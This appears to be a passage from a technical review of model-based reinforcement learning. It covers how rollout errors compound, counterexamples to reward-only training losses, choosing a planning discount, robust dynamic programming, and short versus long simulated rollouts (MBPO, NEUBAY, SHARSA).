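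*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) tested six simulators of networks, such as those of software agents and tools that call one another, on seven network shapes with 50 nodes for up to 48 steps. With most models, the median error first fell and then rose slowly. For one of the better models, the squared error was 0.0018 after one step, 0.00019 after 16 and 0.00027 after 48. The error of a plain graph convolutional network was large from the start and rose from 0.58 to 0.99.

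In their theory, the Lipschitz constant L is the product of a factor for the network's connections and one for the model's weights. For the fully connected network, L is about 225, which would allow an error to grow by a factor of 10⁷⁵ in 32 steps. But that network had the lowest median error of the seven shapes after 32 steps. A Lipschitz constant bounds how much an error can grow in the worst direction, and most errors are not in that direction.

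Song and Cai also report that, for every shape, the planning loss was much larger at 32 steps than at one. Their analysis adds up rewards over the horizon, so part of the increase may only reflect the larger total reward. A wrong assumption about the links had a clearer effect. When the links changed over time, models trained on changing links had errors about eleven times smaller after 32 steps than the same models trained on fixed links, and did better in all 36 comparisons.

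A large forecast error may not affect which action is chosen. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the error shared by all candidate actions from the error that differs between them. The shared error was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, but in six of those 14, correcting only the differing error improved the choice of actions more than correcting only the shared error. A shared error can be harmless, as the wrong wear probability was for the two-condition machine. In a separate test with another model, however, correcting the shared error helped more on two tasks.

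### Predicting rewards instead of states

If predicted states cause the trouble, one could train a model only to predict rewards. A popular training loss, named after the game-playing program MuZero, measures how far the model's predicted rewards are from the real ones at every step when the recorded actions are replayed in the model from a recorded state. Jiang gives two counterexamples to this approach.

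In one of them, the first move leads to state A or state C with equal probability. In A, going left earns 1 and going right earns nothing, while in C it is the other way round. A planner who looks at the state before acting can always earn 1. Now compare two models on data with random actions:

- The true model draws A or C at random, independently of what happened in the recorded episode. Its predicted reward is wrong by 1 half of the time, so its average squared error is 1/2.
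- A false model always leads to a state B, where both actions earn 1/2. Its prediction is wrong by 1/2 every time, so its average squared error is only 1/4.

The false model therefore has the lower loss, however much data there is. Under that model the good policy is worth 1/2 instead of 1, so a planner would choose a safe alternative worth 0.6 over it. The failure occurs because the recorded actions do not depend on the states drawn from the model.

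In the other counterexample, the environment is deterministic. An episode has H periods, and the reward depends only on the last action, with left earning 1 and right earning nothing. A false model has the same rewards, except that it assigns 100 to going right in every period. If actions are chosen at random, the data contradict this reward only when an episode consists entirely of right moves, which happens about once in a billion episodes when H is 30. The plug-in planner goes right in every period and earns nothing.

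The false model's state also includes a record of past moves, which the real process's state does not, so comparing predicted and real next states would immediately show that the model is wrong. The amount of data needed here therefore grows exponentially with the horizon only because of the training loss, even though the log covers every real state and action well.

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, show that a wider family of value-aware losses, as normally used, does not always recover the correct model and values. They propose corrections and find that deterministic models can be enough to predict values accurately, though well-calibrated random models still have advantages.

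*Predict the Reward, Not the World* drops the simulation. Its agents write machine-learning programs and must choose which ones to run. The paper argues that a simulated run contains no new evidence, because it is computed from information the agent already has. The best judge that predicts which program will score higher without simulating is therefore at least as good as any judge that simulates first.

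The paper also constructs an example in which each program's log contains one entry for success and ten irrelevant entries, all either 0 or 1. The better program succeeds 80 percent of the time, and its irrelevant entries are 1 in 10 percent of cases. The worse program succeeds 30 percent of the time, and its irrelevant entries are 1 in 90 percent of cases. If the simulator has only one rate per program, the best fit is 0.16 for the better program and 0.85 for the worse one. The planner then picks the worse program every time, even with unlimited data.

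In the experiment, a language model trained on 5,000 pairs of executed programs picked the better program in 79.4 percent of 12,438 other pairs. The same model scored 54.5 percent before this training, and general-purpose language models scored 53 to 62 percent. On the 501 pairs where both programs were new to it, the trained model scored 71.5 percent. With the trained model, three agents finished their tasks 4.4 to 7.5 times as fast, and their average scores were higher or at most 0.01 lower, in one run on each of ten tasks.

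These results favour learning from real outcomes, but they don't isolate the effect of compounding errors, because the direct judge had learned from thousands of executions and the general-purpose models had not. A fair test would compare the judge with a simulator trained on the same executions.

### Whether more data of the same kind helps

The planner can fit the model to a quarter, half and all of the data, and test each resulting policy in reality. If sampling error is the main problem, the policy loss keeps shrinking. Quadrupling the data cuts the loss to about half if it falls as 1/√N, and to about a quarter if it falls as 1/N. If the policy's reward levels off below what another policy is known to achieve, more data of the same kind will not close the gap.

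Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, show that in linear systems the better way to fit a model depends on whether the planner observes the whole state. When it does, the avoidable part of the forecast error falls as 1/N, where N is the amount of data, and a model fitted to single steps and applied repeatedly gives the most accurate long forecasts. When part of the state is hidden and the planner ignores this, some error remains however much data there is, and a model fitted directly to several steps ahead does better.

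The remaining error can make a controller destabilize a system that would be stable without control. In one example with a hidden state, controllers based on the single-step model did this in averages over 2,500 simulated data sets of up to 3,000 observations. Only the model fitted directly to predict several steps ahead produced stable control.

Held-out data from the same log cannot replace real trials, because they are missing the same actions as the rest of the log. If earnings level off, the next step is to collect a different kind of data. For the machine with untried speeds, a few trial runs at each speed would help more than years of the old log. For the options that may or may not end, following each one for 100 periods instead of ten lowers the estimated chance of ending to 0.9 percent. The estimated value rises to 52.6, close to the true 54.6, and the planner chooses correctly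 even though the model is still wrong. If new data from the states the planner reaches don't help, the planner needs a richer set of candidate models.

Rare events can make this test misleading. If an option has a 1 percent chance of ending each period and no ending has been recorded, the estimated chance stays at zero as the log grows from 20 periods to 40 and then 80. The loss seems to have levelled off, although it comes entirely from sampling error and may disappear once the first ending is recorded.

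## Whether to plan cautiously or less far ahead

A planner who distrusts an estimated model can discount the future more heavily than the problem requires, plan for the worst model consistent with the data, or simulate only a few steps at a time. Each precaution has a drawback, so it is worthwhile only if the errors it prevents would have done more harm.

### A smaller planning discount

In the earlier example, an option pays 1 per period forever, but the estimated model gives it a 1 percent chance of ending each period. At γ = 0.99, the plug-in planner chooses a safe income of 0.6 per period instead and loses 40 percent of the attainable value. If it solves the same wrong model with a discount factor of 0.9, it values the option at 9.2 and the safe income at 6, so it takes the option and loses nothing.

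But if the option really does have a 1 percent chance of ending, the model is perfect, and a planner who uses a discount factor of 0.9 still takes the option. At the true discount factor, the option is worth 50 and the safe income 60, so this precaution lowers the value the planner gets by 16 percent.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) analyse this trade-off in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They separate the true discount factor, which is part of the problem and is used to evaluate policies, from the planning discount, which the planner chooses. Planners had long used shorter horizons to save computing time. Jiang and colleagues argue that a shorter horizon can also produce a better policy, because it reduces overfitting.

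The argument relies on counting the policies that would be optimal under some set of transition probabilities, with the rewards held fixed. With a planning discount of 0, only the immediate reward matters, so the same policy is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, barring ties. With a planning discount close to 1, a problem with S states and A actions has at least A^(S−2) such policies, unless every state offers the same highest reward. For ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

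Raising the planning discount factor never removes a candidate, meaning a policy that is optimal in some model. The proof starts with a model in which a policy is optimal at the lower discount factor, then gives every state the same extra chance of staying where it is. If that chance is chosen correctly, every policy's value at the higher discount factor is the same multiple of its value in the original model at the lower one, so the same policy is still optimal. With more candidates, noise in the estimated model is more likely to make a poor one look best.

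The resulting bound has two terms. Let H be the true effective horizon and h the planning horizon, which is 1/(1 − planning discount). With known rewards between 0 and 1 and n samples of every state-action pair, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

policy loss ≤ (H − h) + 2h²·√(log(2SA·|Π|/δ)/(2n))

|Π| is the number of candidate policies. The first term is the price of short-sightedness, and it disappears when h equals H. The second is the price of model error. It grows with h and shrinks with n, so the bound favours longer planning horizons as data accumulate.

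The bound is a poor guide to choosing h. With ten states, two actions, H = 100, δ = 0.05 and all 1,024 policies as candidates, the bound is smallest at a planning horizon of about 10 when there are 10,000 samples per state-action pair. At that horizon, it only guarantees a loss of at most 95 out of a possible 100. The full horizon does not minimise the bound until there are about 1.1 million samples per pair.

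The h² in the second term comes from a crude way of adding up errors, which Azar and colleagues had improved on. If we replace that term with the sharper rate, h^1.5/√n, and ignore constants and logarithms in both versions, the bound favours the full horizon of 100 from about 225 samples per pair instead of 40,000. Much of the theoretical case for shortening the horizon therefore depends on a loose bound.

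The experiments are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. Each action could lead to five of the ten states. For each problem, they simulated 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 trajectories. Each trajectory had ten random actions, so the data sets averaged about 2.5 to 25 observations per state-action pair. They then computed plug-in policies with planning discount factors from 0 to 0.99 and measured each policy's loss under the true discount factor.

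In a typical problem, the loss was U-shaped in the planning discount factor, with its minimum well below the true discount factor. The best planning discount factor rose with the amount of data in almost every problem, but its average stayed between 0.4 and 0.65. Even with 50 trajectories, planning with the true discount factor was worse on average than planning with a lower one.

The average losses from this mistake were fairly small, though, at most about 4 reward units in problems where plug-in policies earn roughly 70 to 80. These problems also suit short-sighted planning, because every action scatters the process over half of the states, so the effect of a choice fades within a few periods.

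Planning less far ahead does more harm with the two-condition machine. Even with the correct wear probability, an owner whose planning discount is below 0.87 never repairs the machine, because the later benefit is discounted too heavily to justify the repair. With ten tries and a planning discount of 0.9, the owner gives up repairs if there are two wear-outs, while at the true discount factor of 0.99 it takes three. The lower discount raises the average loss from 0.6 to 2.4.

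Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in a planner that had an exact simulator but too little time to use it fully. The planner searched a tree of simulated futures before each move in RockSample, a benchmark in which a rover collects valuable rocks. An intermediate search depth earned the most reward whether the planner simulated 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 trajectories per move, and the best depth grew with the number of trajectories.

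When the model is misspecified, the best planning discount need not approach the true one as data accumulate. In the earlier example of options that either never end or end quickly, the planner assumes that all options have the same chance of ending and wrongly takes the safe income at γ = 0.99. A planning horizon below about 60 periods corrects that choice, and collecting more records of the same kind does not raise this limit.

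### Guarding against the worst plausible model

Robust dynamic programming keeps the true discount factor and replaces the single estimated model with a set of models. For each state s and action a, the planner chooses an uncertainty set U(s, a) of plausible next-state distributions and then solves

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ · min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′)·V(s′) ]

The minimum makes this the Bellman equation of a game in which the planner picks an action and an adversary picks the least favourable distribution in the set. In Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, the set contains every distribution under which the observed counts are not too unlikely. The adversary's problem then reduces to a search over a single number, so a robust policy takes little more computing than an ordinary one. In *Robust dynamic programming*,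 Iyengar (2002) independently obtained similar results and set out the conditions under which the equation is valid.

Both works justify the method by the sensitivity of plug-in policies. Nilim and El Ghaoui describe optimal solutions as very sensitive to the transition probabilities in their conference paper, but write only that they "may be very sensitive" in the abstract of their 2005 journal article. Iyengar writes, citing earlier work, that ignoring estimation errors can seriously degrade performance. It does in some cases, but the plug-in policies computed from the mail-order company's data lost less than 1 percent.

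Robust planning is the same as heavier discounting in one special case, where the adversary may redirect a share k of the probability to any state. The adversary will choose the state with the lowest value whatever the planner does, so this part of the penalty is the same for every action. The rest is the plug-in problem with a discount factor of γ(1 − k). With γ = 0.99 and k = 0.01, the effective horizon falls from 100 periods to about 50.

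Caution can lose a lot of value when the estimate is good. Suppose the two-condition machine has a true wear probability of 0.1 and wears out once in ten tries, so the estimate is exactly right. A 95 percent likelihood set still runs from about 0.006 to 0.37. At 0.37, never repairing earns 80.5 and repairing earns 73, so the robust owner never repairs. At the true probability, never repairing loses about a tenth of the attainable value. Averaged over all outcomes of the ten tries, the robust policy loses 6.0 and the plug-in policy loses 0.6. With three wear-outs in thirty tries, the set is just narrow enough for the robust owner to repair.

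Caution would help if the true wear probability were 0.4. The best policy would then be never to repair, and the average loss would be about 0.05 for the robust owner and 1.5 for the plug-in owner.

The stakes are higher when a mistake is permanent. In the earlier example, the option has a true 1 percent chance of ending per period, the safe income is 0.6, γ = 0.999 and the planner has data from 100 periods. The plug-in planner loses 31 percent on average because the sample often contains no ending. After 100 periods without an ending, a 95 percent likelihood set still includes an ending chance of 1.9 percent, so the robust planner takes the safe income and loses nothing. If the option never ends, however, the robust planner forgoes 40 percent of the attainable value until the data contain about 2,900 periods without an ending, while the plug-in planner chooses the option from the start.

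Pessimism hurts performance even more when many states are uncertain and their errors are independent. The robust Bellman equation requires what Iyengar calls rectangularity, which means that the adversary's choice for one state and action does not limit its choices for others. Nilim and El Ghaoui start with a joint likelihood region, where the estimates for all states share one allowance for error. To make the problem solvable, they project this region onto each state separately, which gives every state the whole allowance at once.

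Independent sampling errors almost never line up in this way. The chance that ten of them are all at least one standard error too favourable is about one in a hundred million. If a plan passes through 100 states whose errors are equally large and equally weighted, the combined error is typically ten times a single error, but the worst cases add up to a hundred times. Planning against the adversary therefore allows for the same one-sided errors as the simulation lemma.

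Iyengar acknowledges that rectangularity is not always appropriate. Nilim and El Ghaoui also warn against the common shortcut of giving each probability its own interval, because it represents statistical uncertainty badly and can lead to very conservative policies. But a robust policy offers a guarantee that a plug-in policy lacks. The method in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* builds a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value over that region. With at least the chosen probability, the policy earns no less than that value. The guarantee does not limit how far the policy falls short of the full-information optimum.

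### Short simulated rollouts

Builders of learned simulators mostly chose to simulate less. A rollout is a sequence of states and rewards that the model generates under some policy. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, introduced a method called model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which became the standard way to keep rollouts short. It repeats four steps:

1. Act in the real environment and store the observed transitions.
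2. Fit a group of neural networks to the stored data.
3. Start many rollouts from stored real states, and run each for only k steps.
4. Improve the policy on the simulated data with a method that also learns a value function.

Short rollouts can still cover a long task because they can start anywhere in a real episode. The learned value function estimates the return after step k, so the planner does not have to discount more heavily.

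Their return bound depends on two distances, both in total variation. One, ε_π, is how far the new policy's choices can be from those of the policy that gathered the data. The other, ε_m, is the model's one-step error in the states that the new policy reaches. For rewards of at most 1, their three terms combine into two:

real return ≥ estimated return − 2·[γ^k·ε_π/(1 − γ)² + k·ε_m/(1 − γ)]

The estimated return comes from following the old policy in reality and then the new policy in the model for k steps. Longer rollouts reduce the bound's term for reliance on old data and increase its term for model error. One more step improves the bound as long as γ^k·ε_π is larger than ε_m. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best rollout length is about 69 steps if ε_m is 0.05, about 10 if it is 0.09, and zero if it is above 0.1.

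The bound illustrates the trade-off but guarantees nothing in this example, because at 69 steps it allows a shortfall of about 1,700 when no policy can earn more than 100. The planner also cannot measure ε_m before trying the new policy. An earlier version of the bound replaces ε_m with the error on the old data plus 2ε_π. That sum is always larger than ε_π, so the best rollout length under this version is always zero. Janner and colleagues therefore measured how quickly a model's error grows as the policy changes. The error grew more slowly for models with more training data, which they used to justify short rollouts.

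In experiments on simulated robots, MBPO learned much faster than methods without a model. On a four-legged robot, it did as well after 300,000 real steps as its model-free counterpart did after 3 million. For a one-legged hopper, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training, but single-step rollouts gave much of the same benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but policies trained on them did worse than policies trained on shorter ones. At 500 steps, the model was too inaccurate to be useful.

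*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) builds on MBPO but adapts the rollouts to where the model is reliable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches short rollouts, on the grounds that learned models are often accurate over short horizons even when long rollouts are unreliable.

### Long rollouts without a pessimism penalty

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, found that short rollouts can be less safe than long ones when a planner has only a fixed log of data. Most methods for such planners combine short rollouts with a penalty on actions the log does not cover. Ni and colleagues dropped the penalty and ran rollouts for hundreds of steps.

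NEUBAY trains 100 networks on the logged data and treats them as equally plausible models. Each rollout uses one network throughout, and the policy maximises the average return over all of them. A plug-in policy uses only one model, but neither approach is deliberately pessimistic. NEUBAY's policy also uses the history of the current episode, so it can adapt when it runs in the real environment.

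A toy problem shows how NEUBAY's approach can help. There are two slot machines, and the log covers only one, which pays out half the time. A planner with a strong enough penalty never tries the other machine. NEUBAY's approach tries it briefly and then stays with the better one. This loses a little if the new machine is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

Long rollouts help because of how the learner values an action. After H simulated steps, the estimate is

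r₁ + γ·r₂ + … + γ^(H−1)·r_H + γ^H·Q

The r's are simulated rewards, and Q is the learned value of the state and action where the rollout stops. The simulation doesn't continue past that point, so it can't correct errors in Q. The policy may also favour an action there that the log does not contain, in which case a neural network has to extrapolate the value. The policy tends to choose actions whose values are overestimated, which is known as the optimizer's curse. Suppose Q is 50 too high and γ = 0.99. The error adds 47.5 to the estimate if the rollout lasts 5 steps, 26 if it lasts 64 and 0.3 if it lasts 512. But a longer rollout relies on more simulated rewards, so the model has to remain accurate for longer.

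Ni and colleagues do, however, stop a rollout when the networks' disagreement exceeds a threshold. In the main experiments, this threshold is the largest disagreement on any state and action in the log. They also normalise the networks' internal signals, because without this the predicted states diverged within about ten steps in one test. In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps.

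Stricter thresholds shortened the rollouts and damaged the policies. The table gives average scores on twelve simulated walking and running tasks:

| Share of logged state-action pairs below the disagreement threshold | Average score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 80.1 |
| 99.9% | 69.6 |
| 99% | 45.1 |
| 90% | 22.5 |

The policies from shorter rollouts failed because their estimated values were far too high. Across all the benchmarks, the 90 percent threshold reduced scores to nearly zero on 16 data sets.

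On 33 data sets, NEUBAY was competitive with the leading pessimistic methods and had the best known average score on seven, three of them by a statistically significant margin. It was not better overall. On the twelve walking and running tasks, the best competitor averaged 83.6, and on six maze tasks the best model-based competitor averaged 64.9 against NEUBAY's 28.8. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each data set by testing policies in the real environment, which is common in such comparisons but impossible for a planner who has only logged data.

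The two sets of experiments may differ in their results because only one lets the learner correct overestimates by acting. MBPO keeps acting in the real environment, so the learner soon tries an action it overrates and sees the result, which never happens with a fixed log. How the rollouts end may also matter, since Janner and colleagues ran theirs for a set number of steps and Ni and colleagues stopped theirs when the networks disagreed.

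### Shorter chains of learned values

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) offers what looks like strong evidence for shortening the horizon. Park and colleagues tested methods that learn from a fixed log on four very hard simulated robot tasks: rearranging eight cubes, solving two sizes of a button puzzle, and walking a humanoid through a giant maze. The logs contained 1 million to 1 billion transitions, up to a thousand times the usual size, and the team made sure coverage was good.

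None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, even with a billion transitions, and all four failed completely on the cube tasks. Performance often levelled off far below full success. Enlarging one method's networks up to 35-fold, to 591 million parameters, did not fix this.

None of these methods plans with an estimated model. The ones that learn values by bootstrapping adjust their estimate of each state's value towards the next reward plus their current estimate of the next state's value. An error in one state's estimate therefore becomes part of the target for the state before it. Park and colleagues isolated this effect with a simulated combination lock of up to 4,096 states, where one wrong action sends the agent back to the start. Learning from one step at a time gave much larger value errors than learning from 64 steps at a time, although both methods fitted their own targets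 about equally well. The errors also grew with distance from the goal.

On the robot tasks, adding up the logged rewards over several steps before using a learned value often improved results substantially. So did splitting the policy into one part that sets intermediate goals and another that reaches them. A method called SHARSA combined both ideas. Only SHARSA and a close variant made real progress on all four tasks, and no method mastered all four.

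These findings show that errors compound in learned value functions, but they are not evidence about plug-in policies, and Park and colleagues leave model-based methods to future work. The findings also don't support a smaller planning discount. Using 64 steps at a time helps because it shortens the chain of estimates and so relies less on a learned value, but the agent still cares about rewards equally far in the future. Ni and colleagues' long rollouts help in much the same way, except that the additional rewards come from a simulator instead of the log.

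### Choosing how much caution to use

The planning discount can be chosen from the data by cross-validation. Jiang and colleagues split the observed transitions into three parts, estimated a model from two of them, and computed a plug-in policy for each candidate discount. They then used a model estimated from the third part to evaluate each policy at the true discount factor, and repeated the procedure with the parts exchanged. In the random problems, at every data size, the discount with the highest average value gave a loss close to that of the best fixed discount.

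This procedure guards against sampling error, since each part of the data has its own noise. With small samples, however, it can make a short-sighted policy look better than it is, because a model estimated from few transitions looks less random than reality. Like any test on held-out data from the same log, it also cannot detect missing actions or a false assumption that all the models share.

If the log covers the relevant actions well and mistakes are easy to reverse, as with the machine, a planner with more than a handful of observations has little reason to change the discount factor from its true value. A smaller discount factor is most useful when data are very scarce and an action's effects fade quickly. Robust planning suits decisions that could permanently remove a valuable option, provided the planner would accept a lower average return for protection against the worst case.

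With learned simulators, short rollouts suit a planner who can keep collecting real data. If the planner has only a fixed log, long rollouts are suitable when disagreement among the networks' predictions is a reliable sign of error. The quality of the log also matters. Ni and colleagues' method was among the best on 5 of 7 medium-quality data sets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage. On one narrow-coverage data set, which records a half-trained hopper, adding a pessimism penalty raised the score from 54 to 106, but on the mazes even a small penalty made the results much worse.
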